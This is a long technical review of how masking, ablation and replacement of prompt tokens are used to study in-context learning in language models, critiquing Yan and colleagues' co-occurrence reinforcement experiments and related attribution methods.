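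Averaging over all sizes of S can hide differences between them. If A or B alone is enough, A adds 1 to the empty set, 2/3 on average to sets of one token, 1/3 to sets of two and 0 to the set of three. If both are needed, A adds 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 respectively. The Shapley value is 1/2 in both cases, so I would report the result for each size of S as well as the average.

Shapley values also compare sets of different sizes, so they include the effect of the amount of intact text. This effect treats all tokens alike, so the Shapley conditions give each token an equal share of it. The differences between tokens' values stay correct, but a token that contributes nothing except being intact can get a value above zero.

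*Explaining by Removing* (2020) reviews 26 methods and judges the Shapley value to be the most complete summary of how a model works, but notes that it is slow to compute and hard for users to interpret. The computing time depends on the prompt's length. Eight tokens have 256 possible masks, which a small model can run quickly, but thirty tokens have more than a billion, so the experimenter has to sample them.

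Leave-one-out needs one run per token, plus one for the full prompt. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that needs fewer runs for long prompts. It estimates all the leave-one-out values with a number of runs that depends on the accuracy required, not on the prompt's length. It assumes that the joint effects of groups of tokens shrink fast enough as the groups get larger. Because the algorithm still estimates leave-one-out values, a token with a perfect substitute still has an effect of zero.

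### Regression on random ablations

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to estimate many effects at once from random ablations, which remove parts of an input. The method splits a context into sentences, deletes random subsets, and records the probability p of the model's original answer each time. It then fits a linear model with one coefficient per sentence. The linear model predicts the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), because a linear model of p itself could predict impossible probabilities such as 1.2. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, since an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In the paper's main example, 32 ablations were enough for 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would have needed a separate run for each sentence.

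*ContextCite* samples every subset of sentences with equal probability, so the number kept varies, but with 98 sentences it is almost always between 35 and 63. In effect, it tests each sentence with about half of the others present. If either of two sentences is enough, each matters only when the other is missing, which is half the time, so its expected coefficient on a 0-to-1 outcome is about 1/2 before LASSO shrinks it. The coefficient is also about 1/2 if both sentences are needed. With five interchangeable sentences, the other four are all missing in only one ablation in sixteen, so the coefficient falls to about 0.06.

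This may help explain a poor result in *Cited but Unused* (2026), which tested whether deleting sources reveals where a model got its claims. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, *ContextCite* with 64 ablations scored 0.507 for Qwen2.5-7B. Leave-one-out scored 0.541 on the same claims and up to 0.667 for other models. The paper's explanation is that after a deletion, the model can often recover the same fact from another source or from memory. Preserving fewer tokens would help with duplicate sources, but the model could still use its memory however few were preserved.

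LASSO coefficients can mislead when the number of preserved tokens is fixed. If every mask preserves two of four tokens, the data can't determine the overall level of the effects, so LASSO selects the level that gives the smallest total of absolute coefficients. For true effects of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the result is 0.3, 0, 0 and −0.1. These coefficients fit all six outcomes perfectly, but they make two useful tokens look useless and a useless one look harmful. Mixing several counts prevents this, provided the amount of intact text has no effect of its own.

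Regression is most useful when there are too many masks to run them all. It accounts for which other tokens were preserved, while a simple difference in means treats their effects as noise. *Datamodels* (2022) compared the two methods on random subsets of training examples and found that regression needed far fewer subsets to predict equally well.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues later applied the same regression to smaller units, single tokens, in their 2025 work on attention. Kang and colleagues extended it to interactions by adding terms for groups of words, and chose the masks so that an error-correcting code could identify the few groups that matter. On long inputs, their method predicted the model's output under new random masks up to 20% better than scores for separate words did. By their formula, however, an input of 1,000 words needs tens of thousands of runs. In language models, a group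 of words that interacts strongly usually contains smaller groups that interact too, and *ProxySPEX* (2025) uses this pattern to reduce the number of runs. Its fitted model also yields Shapley values directly.

### A fixed number is not a fixed proportion

Yan and colleagues' random sentences have five to ten tokens, so two preserved tokens make up 40% of the shortest sentences and 20% of the longest. A prompt with twenty copies contains 60 random tokens for the shortest sentences and 160 for the longest. Averaging over all lengths with two tokens preserved therefore mixes prompts with quite different amounts of disruption.

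Length also changes the contrast, because the formula subtracts the average effect of the other tokens. If one token has an effect of 0.4 and the others have effects that add up to 0.2, the contrast is 0.333 in a sentence of four tokens and 0.378 in a sentence of ten, so the same token would appear to matter more in the longer sentence.

Fixing the proportion instead causes a different problem in short sentences. Preserving 20% keeps two tokens out of ten but only one out of five, and a single preserved token has no preserved partner within its own copy. In a sentence of seven tokens, 20% would be 1.4 tokens, which can't be preserved exactly. The simplest solution is to use sentences of one length, which fixes both the number and the proportion. If the lengths have to vary, as they do in real prompts, the experimenter can compare masks separately for each length and then combine the results.

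## What repeated random sentences showed

If every token of a random sentence is preserved, a large model eventually predicts the sentence almost perfectly. Yan and colleagues found that the average token probability in such sentences rose from near zero to nearly one. In the earlier study by Xu and colleagues, the probability rose less for random strings, perhaps because the models were smaller and had trained on far less text.

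### One, two and four tokens

The experiments that preserved only some tokens mainly used the four LLaMA models (7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters), with three random seeds. When even a single token was preserved, its probability rose from copy to copy. The average probability of two preserved tokens also rose, and that of four rose more. Yan and colleagues concluded that the connection between any two tokens gets stronger each time they appear together in the context, an effect they named token co-occurrence reinforcement.

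With two preserved tokens, the result depended on whether they were adjacent. The average probability of adjacent pairs rose from 0 to about 0.4 within several copies. When random tokens separated the pair, the average probability reached only about 0.2, and the number of tokens in between made little difference.

| Text | Preserved in each copy | Average probability reached |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Everything | nearly 1 |
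| Random tokens | Two adjacent tokens | about 0.4 |
| Random tokens | Two separated tokens | about 0.2 |
| Sentences from books | Four tokens | about 0.8 |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | Four tokens | about 0.5 |

When the masks preserved a closing phrase, averages were higher for longer phrases. The general pattern also held in seven OPT models from Meta (125 million to 30 billion parameters), three LLaMA-2 models, Mistral 7B and GPT-J, though its strength varied.

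### One token's repetition, or a link between two

Only one token recurs in the one-token condition, so this condition can't show a link between two different tokens. The rise in this condition must come from the token's repetition, perhaps helped by the fixed spacing between copies.

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that even one earlier appearance can have this effect. They put a single random word, such as "Promotion", before an unrelated question about the colour of mangoes. In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, the word became more probable as the answer, sometimes by a factor of 10 to 100. Niu and colleagues call this contextual entrainment. Unlike copying by induction heads, it doesn't require an earlier token to reappear as a trigger. *Beyond Semantics* repeats one token among random ones, and the effect was large enough that its plots omit that token because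 its probability was "artificially high".

A token's own repetition also affects the two-token condition, since each preserved token appears in all 20 copies. A model that predicted tokens in proportion to their frequency in the prompt would give a preserved token a probability of 1/L, because the token fills one position in each sentence of length L. This probability averages 0.14 across lengths from 5 to 10, and it doesn't depend on any link between the two tokens or on the distance between them. Yan and colleagues measured a probability of about 0.2 for separated pairs, also regardless of distance, so most of it could come from each token's own repetition.

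This explanation doesn't account for the additional 0.2 for adjacent pairs, because each token recurs just as often whether or not the two are adjacent. The difference between the averages also understates the effect of adjacency. Call the first token X and the second Y. X follows a random token in both conditions, so its probability should be about the same in both. If that probability is 0.2, Y's must be 0.6 for the average to be 0.4. Being directly after X would then add about 0.4 to Y's probability, twice the difference between the averages.

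For separated pairs, the published averages don't show whether Y gained more than X, so they can't settle whether there was a link.

### From two tokens to four

Yan and colleagues attribute the stronger effect of preserving four tokens to the number of links between them. Each token forms a link with every later one, so two tokens have one link and four have six. But preserving more tokens changes other things too.

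Preserving more tokens also leaves less random text, which may make the pattern easier for a model to detect. For example, twenty copies of an eight-token sentence contain 120 random tokens if two tokens are preserved in each copy and 80 if four are.

More of the preserved tokens also have a preserved token directly before them. Because one copy follows directly after another, the chance of this from the second copy on is

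(k − 1)/(L − 1)

for a sentence of L tokens with k preserved at random. In an eight-token sentence it rises from 14% with two preserved to 43% with four. Adjacent pairs have the stronger effect, so the average would rise even if separated tokens had no links at all.

The average also changes because the first preserved token in a copy, which has no preserved token before it in that copy, makes up half of the average for two tokens but only a quarter for four. If the first token always has a probability of 0.1 and every later one has 0.3, the average is 0.2 with two preserved tokens and 0.25 with four, although no link has become stronger. The same problem affects the comparison between short and long phrases.

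An experimenter could avoid the change in the average by measuring the probability of one token, Y, always keeping X directly before it and varying how many tokens are preserved elsewhere in the sentence. If Y's probability still rose with the number of preserved tokens, the reduction in random text would remain a possible explanation.

### Does it hold for any two tokens?

To show that the effect is general, Yan and colleagues counted how often the average probability of two preserved tokens was higher than at the start. Within a few copies it almost always was, in both random and real sentences. A sample of 1,000 random pairs is large enough to show that exceptions are rare, but even if the sample contained none, up to about 0.3% of all pairs could still be exceptions, at the 95% confidence level.

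However, the count ignores the size of the increase. A rise from 0.00003 to 0.0001 counts as much as a rise to 0.6, and the token's own repetition could easily produce the smaller rise. The count is therefore good evidence that almost any two preserved tokens become more probable, but not that almost any two become linked.

Yan and colleagues found that the strength of the effect differed clearly between pairs of identical tokens, pairs that the model represents similarly, and unrelated pairs. Identical pairs gained more than similar ones. But preserving the same token in two positions makes it appear 40 times in the prompt instead of 20, so we would expect a larger gain from the token's repetition alone.

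Models also seem to continue repeated patterns better when the tokens are common. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) found this in Pythia and Llama models with repeated patterns of random tokens. It used a token's position in the vocabulary as a rough guide to its frequency, because common tokens tend to come early. Sampling uniformly from the vocabulary mixes common and rare tokens, so an average over random sentences may not describe either kind well.

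Yan and colleagues' results for real text are harder to interpret. They take the gap between 0.8 for books and 0.5 for Wikipedia as a sign that the relationship between tokens matters, but sentence length could also explain it. Their example from the books is "A little," he admitted, while their Wikipedia example describes when the Bintulu Government Secondary School was built. Four preserved tokens would be more than half of the first sentence but a much smaller part of the second. If this difference is typical, the Wikipedia prompts contained more random text per preserved token.

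Real sentences also contain pairs of words that the model already associates from training, a problem that random sentences mostly avoid. Wibisono and Wang (2024), in *How In-Context Learning Emerges from Training on Unstructured Data*, use "co-occurrence" in a different sense, for words that appear together in the training text. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 three English words with their Indonesian translations, followed by a fourth English word. It translated "elephant" correctly but failed on "soon". They suggest that the model relied on familiar word pairs rather than learning a general rule from the examples.

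### Keeping both tokens but never together

An experimenter could separate the effect of a token's own repetition from that of a link between two tokens, X and Y, by varying whether both are preserved in the same copies of a sentence. Each prompt would have 20 copies followed by a final one, with X and Y each appearing in ten of the 20. In the "together" version, ten randomly chosen copies would contain both tokens and the other ten would contain neither. In the "apart" version, ten randomly chosen copies would contain X and the other ten would contain Y.

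Both versions contain ten appearances of each token and the same number of random ones. The preserved count is therefore equal over the whole prompt, even though it varies from copy to copy. In the final copy, the experimenter puts either X or a random token in X's usual position and measures the log-probability of Y in its own. The strength of the link is

[log p(Y | together, X) − log p(Y | together, random)] − [log p(Y | apart, X) − log p(Y | apart, random)]

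If Y gains only from its own repetition, all four values are about the same and the result is near zero. If X has become a cue for Y because they shared sentences, the result is positive. The second bracket removes any general benefit of having a familiar token before Y. The result would almost certainly be positive for adjacent pairs, so separated pairs are the more interesting test.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the preserved-token experiment on newer models. Later work on repetition includes *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, by Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), but that paper is about which parts of a model help it recognise strings like "XHXH" as patterned. Two other experiments are closer to the comparison proposed here.

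In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 common words in random order and then repeated the word from the middle of the list. They measured the probability each model gave to every other word as the next one, averaged over 5,000 random orders. Each of these other words had appeared only once, so repetition couldn't favour any of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, the word that had directly followed the repeated one was noticeably more probable than the rest. The base version of Mistral tended to predict the repeated word itself, and Llama-3.1-8B showed hardly any preference. Words two or more places after the repeated one got no comparable boost in any model. Several newer models can therefore link adjacent tokens after seeing them together once, but this experiment found no such link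 between tokens further apart.

*Beyond Semantics* did find an influence across a gap, under more favourable conditions. The researchers placed five three-token groups in a long random text, all with the same middle token, such as "BAH", "CAF" and "XAM". The prompt ended with the first two tokens of one group, so that "XA", for example, should be followed by "M". All five final tokens had followed "A" once, so only the "X", two places before the prediction, could favour "M". Five of the seven models gave the right token the highest probability in most positions. However, the token in the gap was repeated along with the pair, while the gap in Yan and colleagues' separated pairs contains new random tokens in every copy, so it is still unknown whether a link forms across that kind of gap.

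### Larger models

Yan and colleagues found stronger reinforcement in larger models, especially for separated pairs, and took this to mean that larger models are better at following complex patterns in a prompt. But if the effect on separated pairs comes mostly from a token's own repetition, larger models might just be more likely to repeat tokens already in the prompt.

*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of such a tendency in seven Cerebras-GPT models of increasing size. The researchers put one random word before a factual question and measured the change in the word's logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability. The logit rose by 0.82 in the smallest model, with 111 million parameters, and by 1.97 in the largest, with 13 billion. If the other scores stay the same, these increases multiply the word's odds by about 2.3 and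 7. No second token recurs in these prompts, so the trend can't come from links between pairs.

The trend reversed when the context was a meaningful statement. Stating a false answer before the question raised that answer's logit by 9.69 in the smallest model but only 2.30 in the largest. Kukreja and colleagues found the same opposite trends in the Pythia models. They suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns and at discounting claims that conflict with facts learned in training, and that a random word contains no claim to discount.

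Repeating a whole sentence can also raise its probability less in larger models. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, put an opinion statement in the prompt and measured how much more probable the same statement became as a reply. The gain per token fell from 3.91 nats in the smallest Qwen3 model they tested (0.6 billion parameters) to 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter model. Yan and colleagues plotted the probability reached, not the gain, so the two results don't directly conflict. A large model may give a meaningful sentence a higher probability to begin with, which leaves less to gain. Still, the increase with model size found for random sentences may not hold for ordinary text.

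### The explanation from training data

Yan and colleagues attribute reinforcement to "LLMs' efforts to maximize the likelihood" of their training text. If words that have appeared several times in a document are likely to appear again, a model that learns this will make better predictions. To check the premise, they measured recurrence in 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, divided into windows of 1,024 tokens. For each count n, they computed

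P_n = average over words w of P(next token is w | w has already appeared n times)

The probability rose with n, in line with the curves from the repeated prompts.

Part of this rise could come from which words are averaged at each count. For example, one word might have probability 0.02 and another 0.0001, regardless of context. At a count of zero, their average probability is about 0.01. Only the common word is likely to appear 20 times in a window, so if the average covers just the words that reach that count, it rises to 0.02. The average doubles even though earlier appearances made neither word more likely. Plotting words of similar overall frequency separately would prevent this.

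The statistic also tracks one word at a time. It could help explain why a repeated token becomes more probable, but it does not measure whether pairs recur.

Yan and colleagues' training experiment has a similar limitation. They trained three models with 267 million parameters on Wikipedia for 50,000 steps, or about 8.2 billion tokens. Each model read 768 tokens and predicted the next 256. One model had the recurring prompt tokens masked, another had the same number of random tokens masked, and the third saw the full prompt. The model without the recurring tokens made worse predictions than the other two.

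Each model had trained on its own kind of prompt, so the format was familiar. But tokens that recur within 256 positions are mostly very common words, punctuation and names central to the article. Removing them may do more damage than removing random tokens for reasons other than recurrence. A closer control would remove tokens that are equally common but don't recur. Even with that control, the experiment would show that seeing a token earlier helps a model predict it again, not that models learn links between pairs.

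Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) later tested pairs directly in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained small two-layer models on selections of text that differed in how often adjacent pairs recurred. Models trained on text with more repetition developed stronger induction heads. When only 30% of the text windows contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

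Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, left the text unchanged but removed the training signal for repeated pairs. Whenever a token completed a pair that had already appeared in the same window, the training procedure ignored the model's prediction of it. This applied to 31.7% of tokens. Repeats of single tokens still counted, so the experiment isolates pairs in a way that Yan and colleagues' did not. A control model ignored the same number of predictions at random positions. After 5,000 training steps, the researchers showed each model with a billion parameters a random string of 25 tokens and then repeated all but the last:

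| Training | Correct last token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% |
| Random positions ignored | 93.5% |
| Repeated pairs ignored | 13.3% |

This is much stronger evidence that models learn to copy pairs because pairs recur in their training text. But the result may overstate the effect of removing the signal. At every position that still counted, the correct token had not followed the previous token before, so copying an earlier pair was always wrong. The training therefore stopped rewarding copying and also discouraged it.

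Results from the same models cast doubt on a broader claim by Yan and colleagues, that reinforced connections may underlie in-context learning as a whole. Şahin and colleagues tested the models on 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as giving a country's capital after examples with other countries. The model trained without the signal for repeated pairs scored 19.5% on average, close to the ordinary model's 20.6%. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, it scored 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model.

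Other research suggests that models also learn from looser similarities in their training text. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of phrases in the same text with a similar template, whether or not they shared words. They replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one and trained GPT-2 models further on the altered text. Accuracy on in-context tasks fell by 51.1%, compared with 1.5% when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens. Accuracy still fell by 37.9% when they left alone all phrase pairs that ended in the same two tokens. The models' ability to copy an input after seeing examples of copying fell by 81.8%, although the repeated pairs were still in the training text.

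## Masking parts of the demonstrations in real tasks

In ordinary prompts, researchers first tried random replacement on the labels. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* gave language models with up to 175 billion parameters 16 demonstrations of tasks such as sentiment analysis, and drew each label at random from the possible ones. Scores fell by only 2.6 points on average in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. This edit preserves some information, because a random label is still one of the valid answers and, in a task with two labels, is correct half the time. Replacing the labels with random English words, which don't show the model the valid answers, lowered scores by 5 to 16 points in the models that predict a label from a text.

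*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) re-examined these experiments and found that the insensitivity to labels varied across settings. Inverting the labels, so that positive reviews are labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive", is a harder test because it gives the model a consistent rule that contradicts the usual one. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses this test and concludes that small models cannot flip their labels. The labels' existing meanings may be the obstacle, since Gao and Gao's model did follow a swap of "foo" and "bar".

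### Exam questions and answer letters

Yan and colleagues masked much more of the demonstration. They used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and took 20 questions from each of its 57 subjects. Their outcome was the total probability that LLaMA-65B gave to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as its answer. They left the test question intact and edited the demonstrations as follows:

| Part of the demonstration | Example | What they put in its place |
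|---|---|---|
| Question | a statistics problem | random tokens |
| Option contents | "114, 5.23" | random tokens |
| Option names | "A." to "D." | another set, such as "1." to "4." |
| Answer indicator | "Answer:" | a similar word, such as "Reply" |
| Final answer | "D" | nothing; it stayed |

Masking all the questions and option texts left the total probability of the four letters unchanged, but changing the option names and answer indicators cut it sharply. The amount of intact text can't explain this difference, because the questions and option texts make up most of a demonstration.

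The effects of the two edits aren't strictly comparable, however, because random tokens destroy the meaning of a question, while replacing "Answer:" with "Reply" changes only the wording. New option names may also do more than break a repetition. Yan and colleagues seem to have left the final answer unchanged, so a demonstration could list options 1 to 4 and then give the answer "D". The letters might become less probable because the demonstration now lists numbers, or because it no longer makes sense. A fairer comparison would replace the option names with random tokens and mask the same number of tokens in the questions.

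The outcome measure also doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. A model that answered "A" to every question with full confidence would get a perfect result. The experiment shows that LLaMA-65B didn't need readable questions in the demonstrations to learn that it should answer with a letter, but its accuracy could still have depended on those questions being readable.

Because Yan and colleagues replaced the questions instead of deleting them, the prompts stayed the same length. Lengthening a prompt can greatly change a model's internal state even when the added text is meaningless. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, measured how far demonstrations and random text of equal length each moved the internal state from which a model predicts its answer. Random text moved the state 79% as far as real demonstrations did in Llama 3.3 70B, but a third as far or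 less in nine of the twelve models. Ovcharov didn't report how accurately the models answered after the random text, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the benefit of demonstrations remains without their content.

The content of demonstrations can influence an answer even when replacing it does little harm. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 sentences with sentiment labels. When they replaced the sentences with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", accuracy fell mildly, and the recent Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were hardly affected. Every example came with an instruction naming the two possible answers, so the models didn't need to learn them from the demonstrations.

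Qiu and colleagues then edited the original sentences to reverse their sentiment, and corrected the labels to match. For example, "I can say … that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say …", with the label "negative". Every demonstration was still correct, but with all 32 edited, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model treats the reversal as part of the task. Or it may simply link "wonderful" with "negative", since the two now appear together. In either case, the model used the content of the demonstrations. The test with neutral facts had given little reason to expect this. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models lost almost no accuracy with these edits.

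### Solved mathematics problems

Yan and colleagues also tested GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each demonstration had a question, the sentence "Let's think step by step." on a new line, and a worked solution. They replaced more and more of each demonstration with random tokens and measured the probability of that sentence after the test question. Masking the questions lowered this probability. Once they had also masked the line break before the sentence, the demonstrations gave almost no gain.

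They concluded that the line break triggers the sentence because it comes directly before that sentence, as with the adjacent pairs in random text. Cumulative masking can't quite establish this. If the line break and the word "Question:" were each enough to trigger the sentence, the whole effect would seem to come from whichever one they masked second. Masking them in the opposite order would show whether the line break really matters more.

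A second measurement was the probability of the worked solution. It rose with more demonstrations even when their questions were random tokens, but the probability of the solution's first token dropped clearly. A solution contains dozens of tokens, so a change in one of them barely affects the average. The later tokens are also easier to predict because the model can continue from the correct solution so far, while it has to predict the first token from the question.

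In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether newer models could still solve problems when parts of the demonstrations were masked. They replaced the question in each of eight GSM8K demonstrations with "xxx", then the solution too, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is …". Accuracy fell at each step, ending at the level of a prompt with no demonstrations.

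The drop came largely from the scoring, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the models learn to reason from worked examples. The standard script takes the last number in the output as the answer, while the prompt called for an answer in a box, made with a typesetting command. Demonstrations led the models to finish in a form that the script could read. When Cheng and colleagues scored the boxed number instead, most recent models did no better with demonstrations than without them.

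With the scoring corrected, they also replaced half the tokens in the demonstrations with "XXX" or shuffled all the words. In most settings this made little difference to Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. Weaker and older models, such as LLaMA2-7B, solved more problems with demonstrations than without them, so masking results from one generation of models may not carry over to the next. The instruction also told the models to reason step by step. If the demonstrations also prompt this, masking them can't reveal that effect.

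### Planting a connection

Experimenters can also add a connection to the demonstrations and check whether the model's answers follow it. Yan and colleagues did this in two ways with LLaMA-65B on MMLU, after shuffling the answer options so that each letter was correct equally often.

In the first test, they put a polite phrase such as "Looking forward to your choice." before "Answer:" in every demonstration whose answer was D, and added the same phrase to the test question. In the second, they moved the correct option to position D in some or all of the demonstrations, so that D was the answer more often but every demonstration was still correct. The table shows percentage accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is D and for all other questions.

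| Correct answer | Demonstrations | None | One | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | ordinary | 52.3 | 59.7 | 59.5 |
| D | phrase tied to D | 49.5 | 63.6 | 61.6 |
| D | all answers D | 52.3 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| A, B or C | ordinary | 63.4 | 63.7 | 64.4 |
| A, B or C | phrase tied to D | 63.0 | 61.2 | 63.5 |
| A, B or C | all answers D | 63.4 | 64.8 | 58.1 |

With the polite phrase, one demonstration raised accuracy on D questions from 49.5% to 63.6%. One ordinary demonstration raised accuracy by 7 points, so about half of this 14-point gain was not due to the phrase. In a direct comparison of the two conditions with one demonstration, accuracy was 4 points higher with the phrase, a difference of about 11 of the 285 D questions. With five demonstrations it was only 2 points higher, and the difference was no longer significant in Yan and colleagues' own test.

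If the link grew stronger with each co-occurrence, its effect should have increased. The decline is even more puzzling because, unless demonstrations with the answer D were deliberately chosen, only about a quarter of the prompts with one demonstration contained the planted link, compared with about three quarters of those with five. The phrase may therefore have influenced the model partly in some other way. One possible control would use the phrase just as often but before randomly chosen answers, so that it carried no information about D.

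The second test gives much clearer evidence. When every demonstrated answer was D, accuracy on D questions rose with each added demonstration, from 58.7% with one to 77.2% with five. With five demonstrations, it also rose with the share of D answers, from 61.6% when half of the answers had been moved to D to 66.9% when three quarters had. Accuracy on the other questions fell to 58.1%, so the model was choosing D more often, not getting better at the subject. This shift barely shows in the average over all four letters, which was 63.2% with five ordinary demonstrations and 62.8% when all five answers were D.

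As with the random sentences, though, some of the rise could come from the repetition of "D" itself, without any link to "Answer:".

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found a far stronger effect in six newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. The main task was to label short descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks", as "dog" or "cat". When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was 0 to 12%, compared with 51 to 86% when the labels were balanced. LLaMA-65B lost only about 6 points on A, B and C under similar treatment. The most likely reason for the difference is that every MMLU question lists all four letters, whereas Liu's single-label prompts never included "dog" as a possible answer. With one "dog" label among the eight, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 0 to 42%.

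Liu also used five nonsense words as labels, including "foo" and "vex". The models gave these words 42 to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that models treat the demonstrated labels as a complete list of answers, and that this overrides the description's meaning. The low probability of "dog" is weak evidence for this, because in a version of the task with four animals, the correct label had a probability of 0.2% or less even without demonstrations. The nonsense labels may not have raised it. The accuracy results are more convincing. Without demonstrations, three models ranked the correct animal first at least 80% of the time, but with eight identical wrong labels they never did.

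Random labels also lowered accuracy in the four-animal task, from 78–92% to 45–73%. With four possible labels, a random one is right only a quarter of the time, which may be one reason the loss was so much larger than in 2022.

People mostly use models through a chat format, where one-sided labels have a less predictable effect. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the gap between one-sided and balanced labels shrank to 18 points. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one-sided labels gave a better result than balanced ones.

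### Familiar words or repeated strings

"Answer:" could help a model because of what the word means or because it recurs in every demonstration. Bai and colleagues separated these two properties by replacing the format tokens with random strings such as "dsafjkldafdsajk:". In one condition, the same two strings stood in for "Article:" and "Answer:" throughout the prompt, including the final question. In the other, every occurrence got a new string. These are the average accuracies over six classification datasets, with four demonstrations per prompt:

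| Model | Ordinary format tokens | Same random strings | New random strings each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0% | 52.6% | 38.8% |
| Llama 7B | 74.8% | 15.5% | 11.6% |
| Llama 13B | 70.4% | 49.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama 33B | 81.6% | 68.2% | 64.2% |

The ordinary tokens and the fixed strings both recur, but only the ordinary tokens have meaning, so the difference between their columns measures the effect of meaning. This comparison is imperfect because a random string usually splits into more tokens than "Answer:". The fixed and changing strings are equally meaningless and similar in length, so the difference between their columns measures the effect of repetition.

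In Llama 13B, removing the meaning of the format tokens lowered accuracy by 21 points, and removing their repetition lowered it by another 25. In Llama 33B, the drops were 13 and 4 points. More than half of the 13-point drop came from a single dataset, CB, where accuracy fell from 83.3% to 41.1%, so the average is a poor guide to a typical task. On the whole, though, the largest model handled changing format tokens best.

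Llama 7B's accuracy with the fixed strings was so low that it could not fall much further. On sentiment analysis, it scored 11.4%, while guessing between the two possible labels would give about 50%, so it must often have produced something that wasn't a label. Accuracy in this experiment therefore depends on both answering in the right form and choosing the right label, and which of the two got worse can't be determined from the averages.

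Changing the strings leaves some repetition, because every string still ends in a colon and the line breaks stay where they were. The colon comes directly before the label, the position where Yan and colleagues found the strongest effect in random text, so Llama 33B may have relied on it. Varying the colon too would show whether the model lost only 4 points because repetition hardly affects it or because some repetition remained.

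Bai and colleagues also tried to rule out repetition by using a single demonstration, but each random string appeared again in the final question, so the model could still match the two occurrences. In this test, random strings lowered Llama 33B's average accuracy over the six datasets from 71.7% to 54.0%. (The paper gives 76.9% for the ordinary format, which doesn't match its own dataset scores.)

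A milder test of meaning swapped "Article:" and "Answer:", so familiar words recurred in the wrong places. Llama 33B scored 73.2% and Llama 13B scored 63.7%, both higher than with random strings. Familiar words seem to help somewhat even when they mislabel the parts of a demonstration.

Accuracy in newer models also depends on which token recurs. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates one demonstration from the next, trying 30 characters such as a comma, "#" and "&". Each character recurred equally often, but MMLU accuracy with the best and worst characters differed by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B.

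These gaps compare the two extremes of 30 conditions, so they overstate the effect of a typical change. GPT-4o, for example, scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but its average was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The question mark was an outlier, perhaps because it looks like part of a question. When Su and colleagues named the separator in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by 14.2 points. Bad separators probably do some of their harm by making it hard for the model to tell where one demonstration ends and the next begins.

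## What to put in the place of a removed token

The experiments on real prompts used random tokens, runs of "xxx", similar words and neutral facts as replacements. The choice can affect the result, because every replacement also adds something to the prompt. Suppose a model has to label the sentence "The film was great fun" as positive or negative, and the experimenter wants to know how much "great" contributes:

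| Replacement | Edited sentence | What it removes | What it adds | Same length? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random token | The film was incarcer fun | the word's meaning and its grammatical role | a fragment that makes the text odd | yes |
| Random token of the same word class | The film was legal fun | the meaning but not the role | an unrelated meaning | yes |
| Deletion | The film was fun | the word and its position | a new pair of neighbours, "was fun" | no |
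| Neutral symbol | The film was [MASK] fun | the meaning | a symbol that may be unfamiliar to the model | only if the symbol is one token |
| Plausible substitute from another model | The film was good fun | very little | a similar meaning | if the new word has as many tokens |
| Chosen contrasting word | The film was no fun | the praise | evidence for the opposite label | if the new word has as many tokens |

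If "good" replaced "great", the model would almost certainly still answer "positive", but with "no" it probably wouldn't. Both results would be correct, because the first compares "great" with a similar word and the second compares it with an opposite. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that a token's importance only has meaning relative to the altered input that the experimenter chose.

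Deleting tokens is poorly suited to experiments that preserve a fixed number of them. In twenty copies of an eight-token sentence with two tokens preserved in each, deletion would shrink the prompt from 160 tokens to 40. It would also make every separated pair adjacent, and Yan and colleagues found that adjacent pairs behave differently. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) instead blocks attention to the unwanted tokens, so the others keep their positions.

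### The expected output

A single random token is one draw from many possible ones, and an unlucky draw could mislead. The quantity of interest is the average over all of them:

v(S) = sum over r of q(r) × f(x_S, r)

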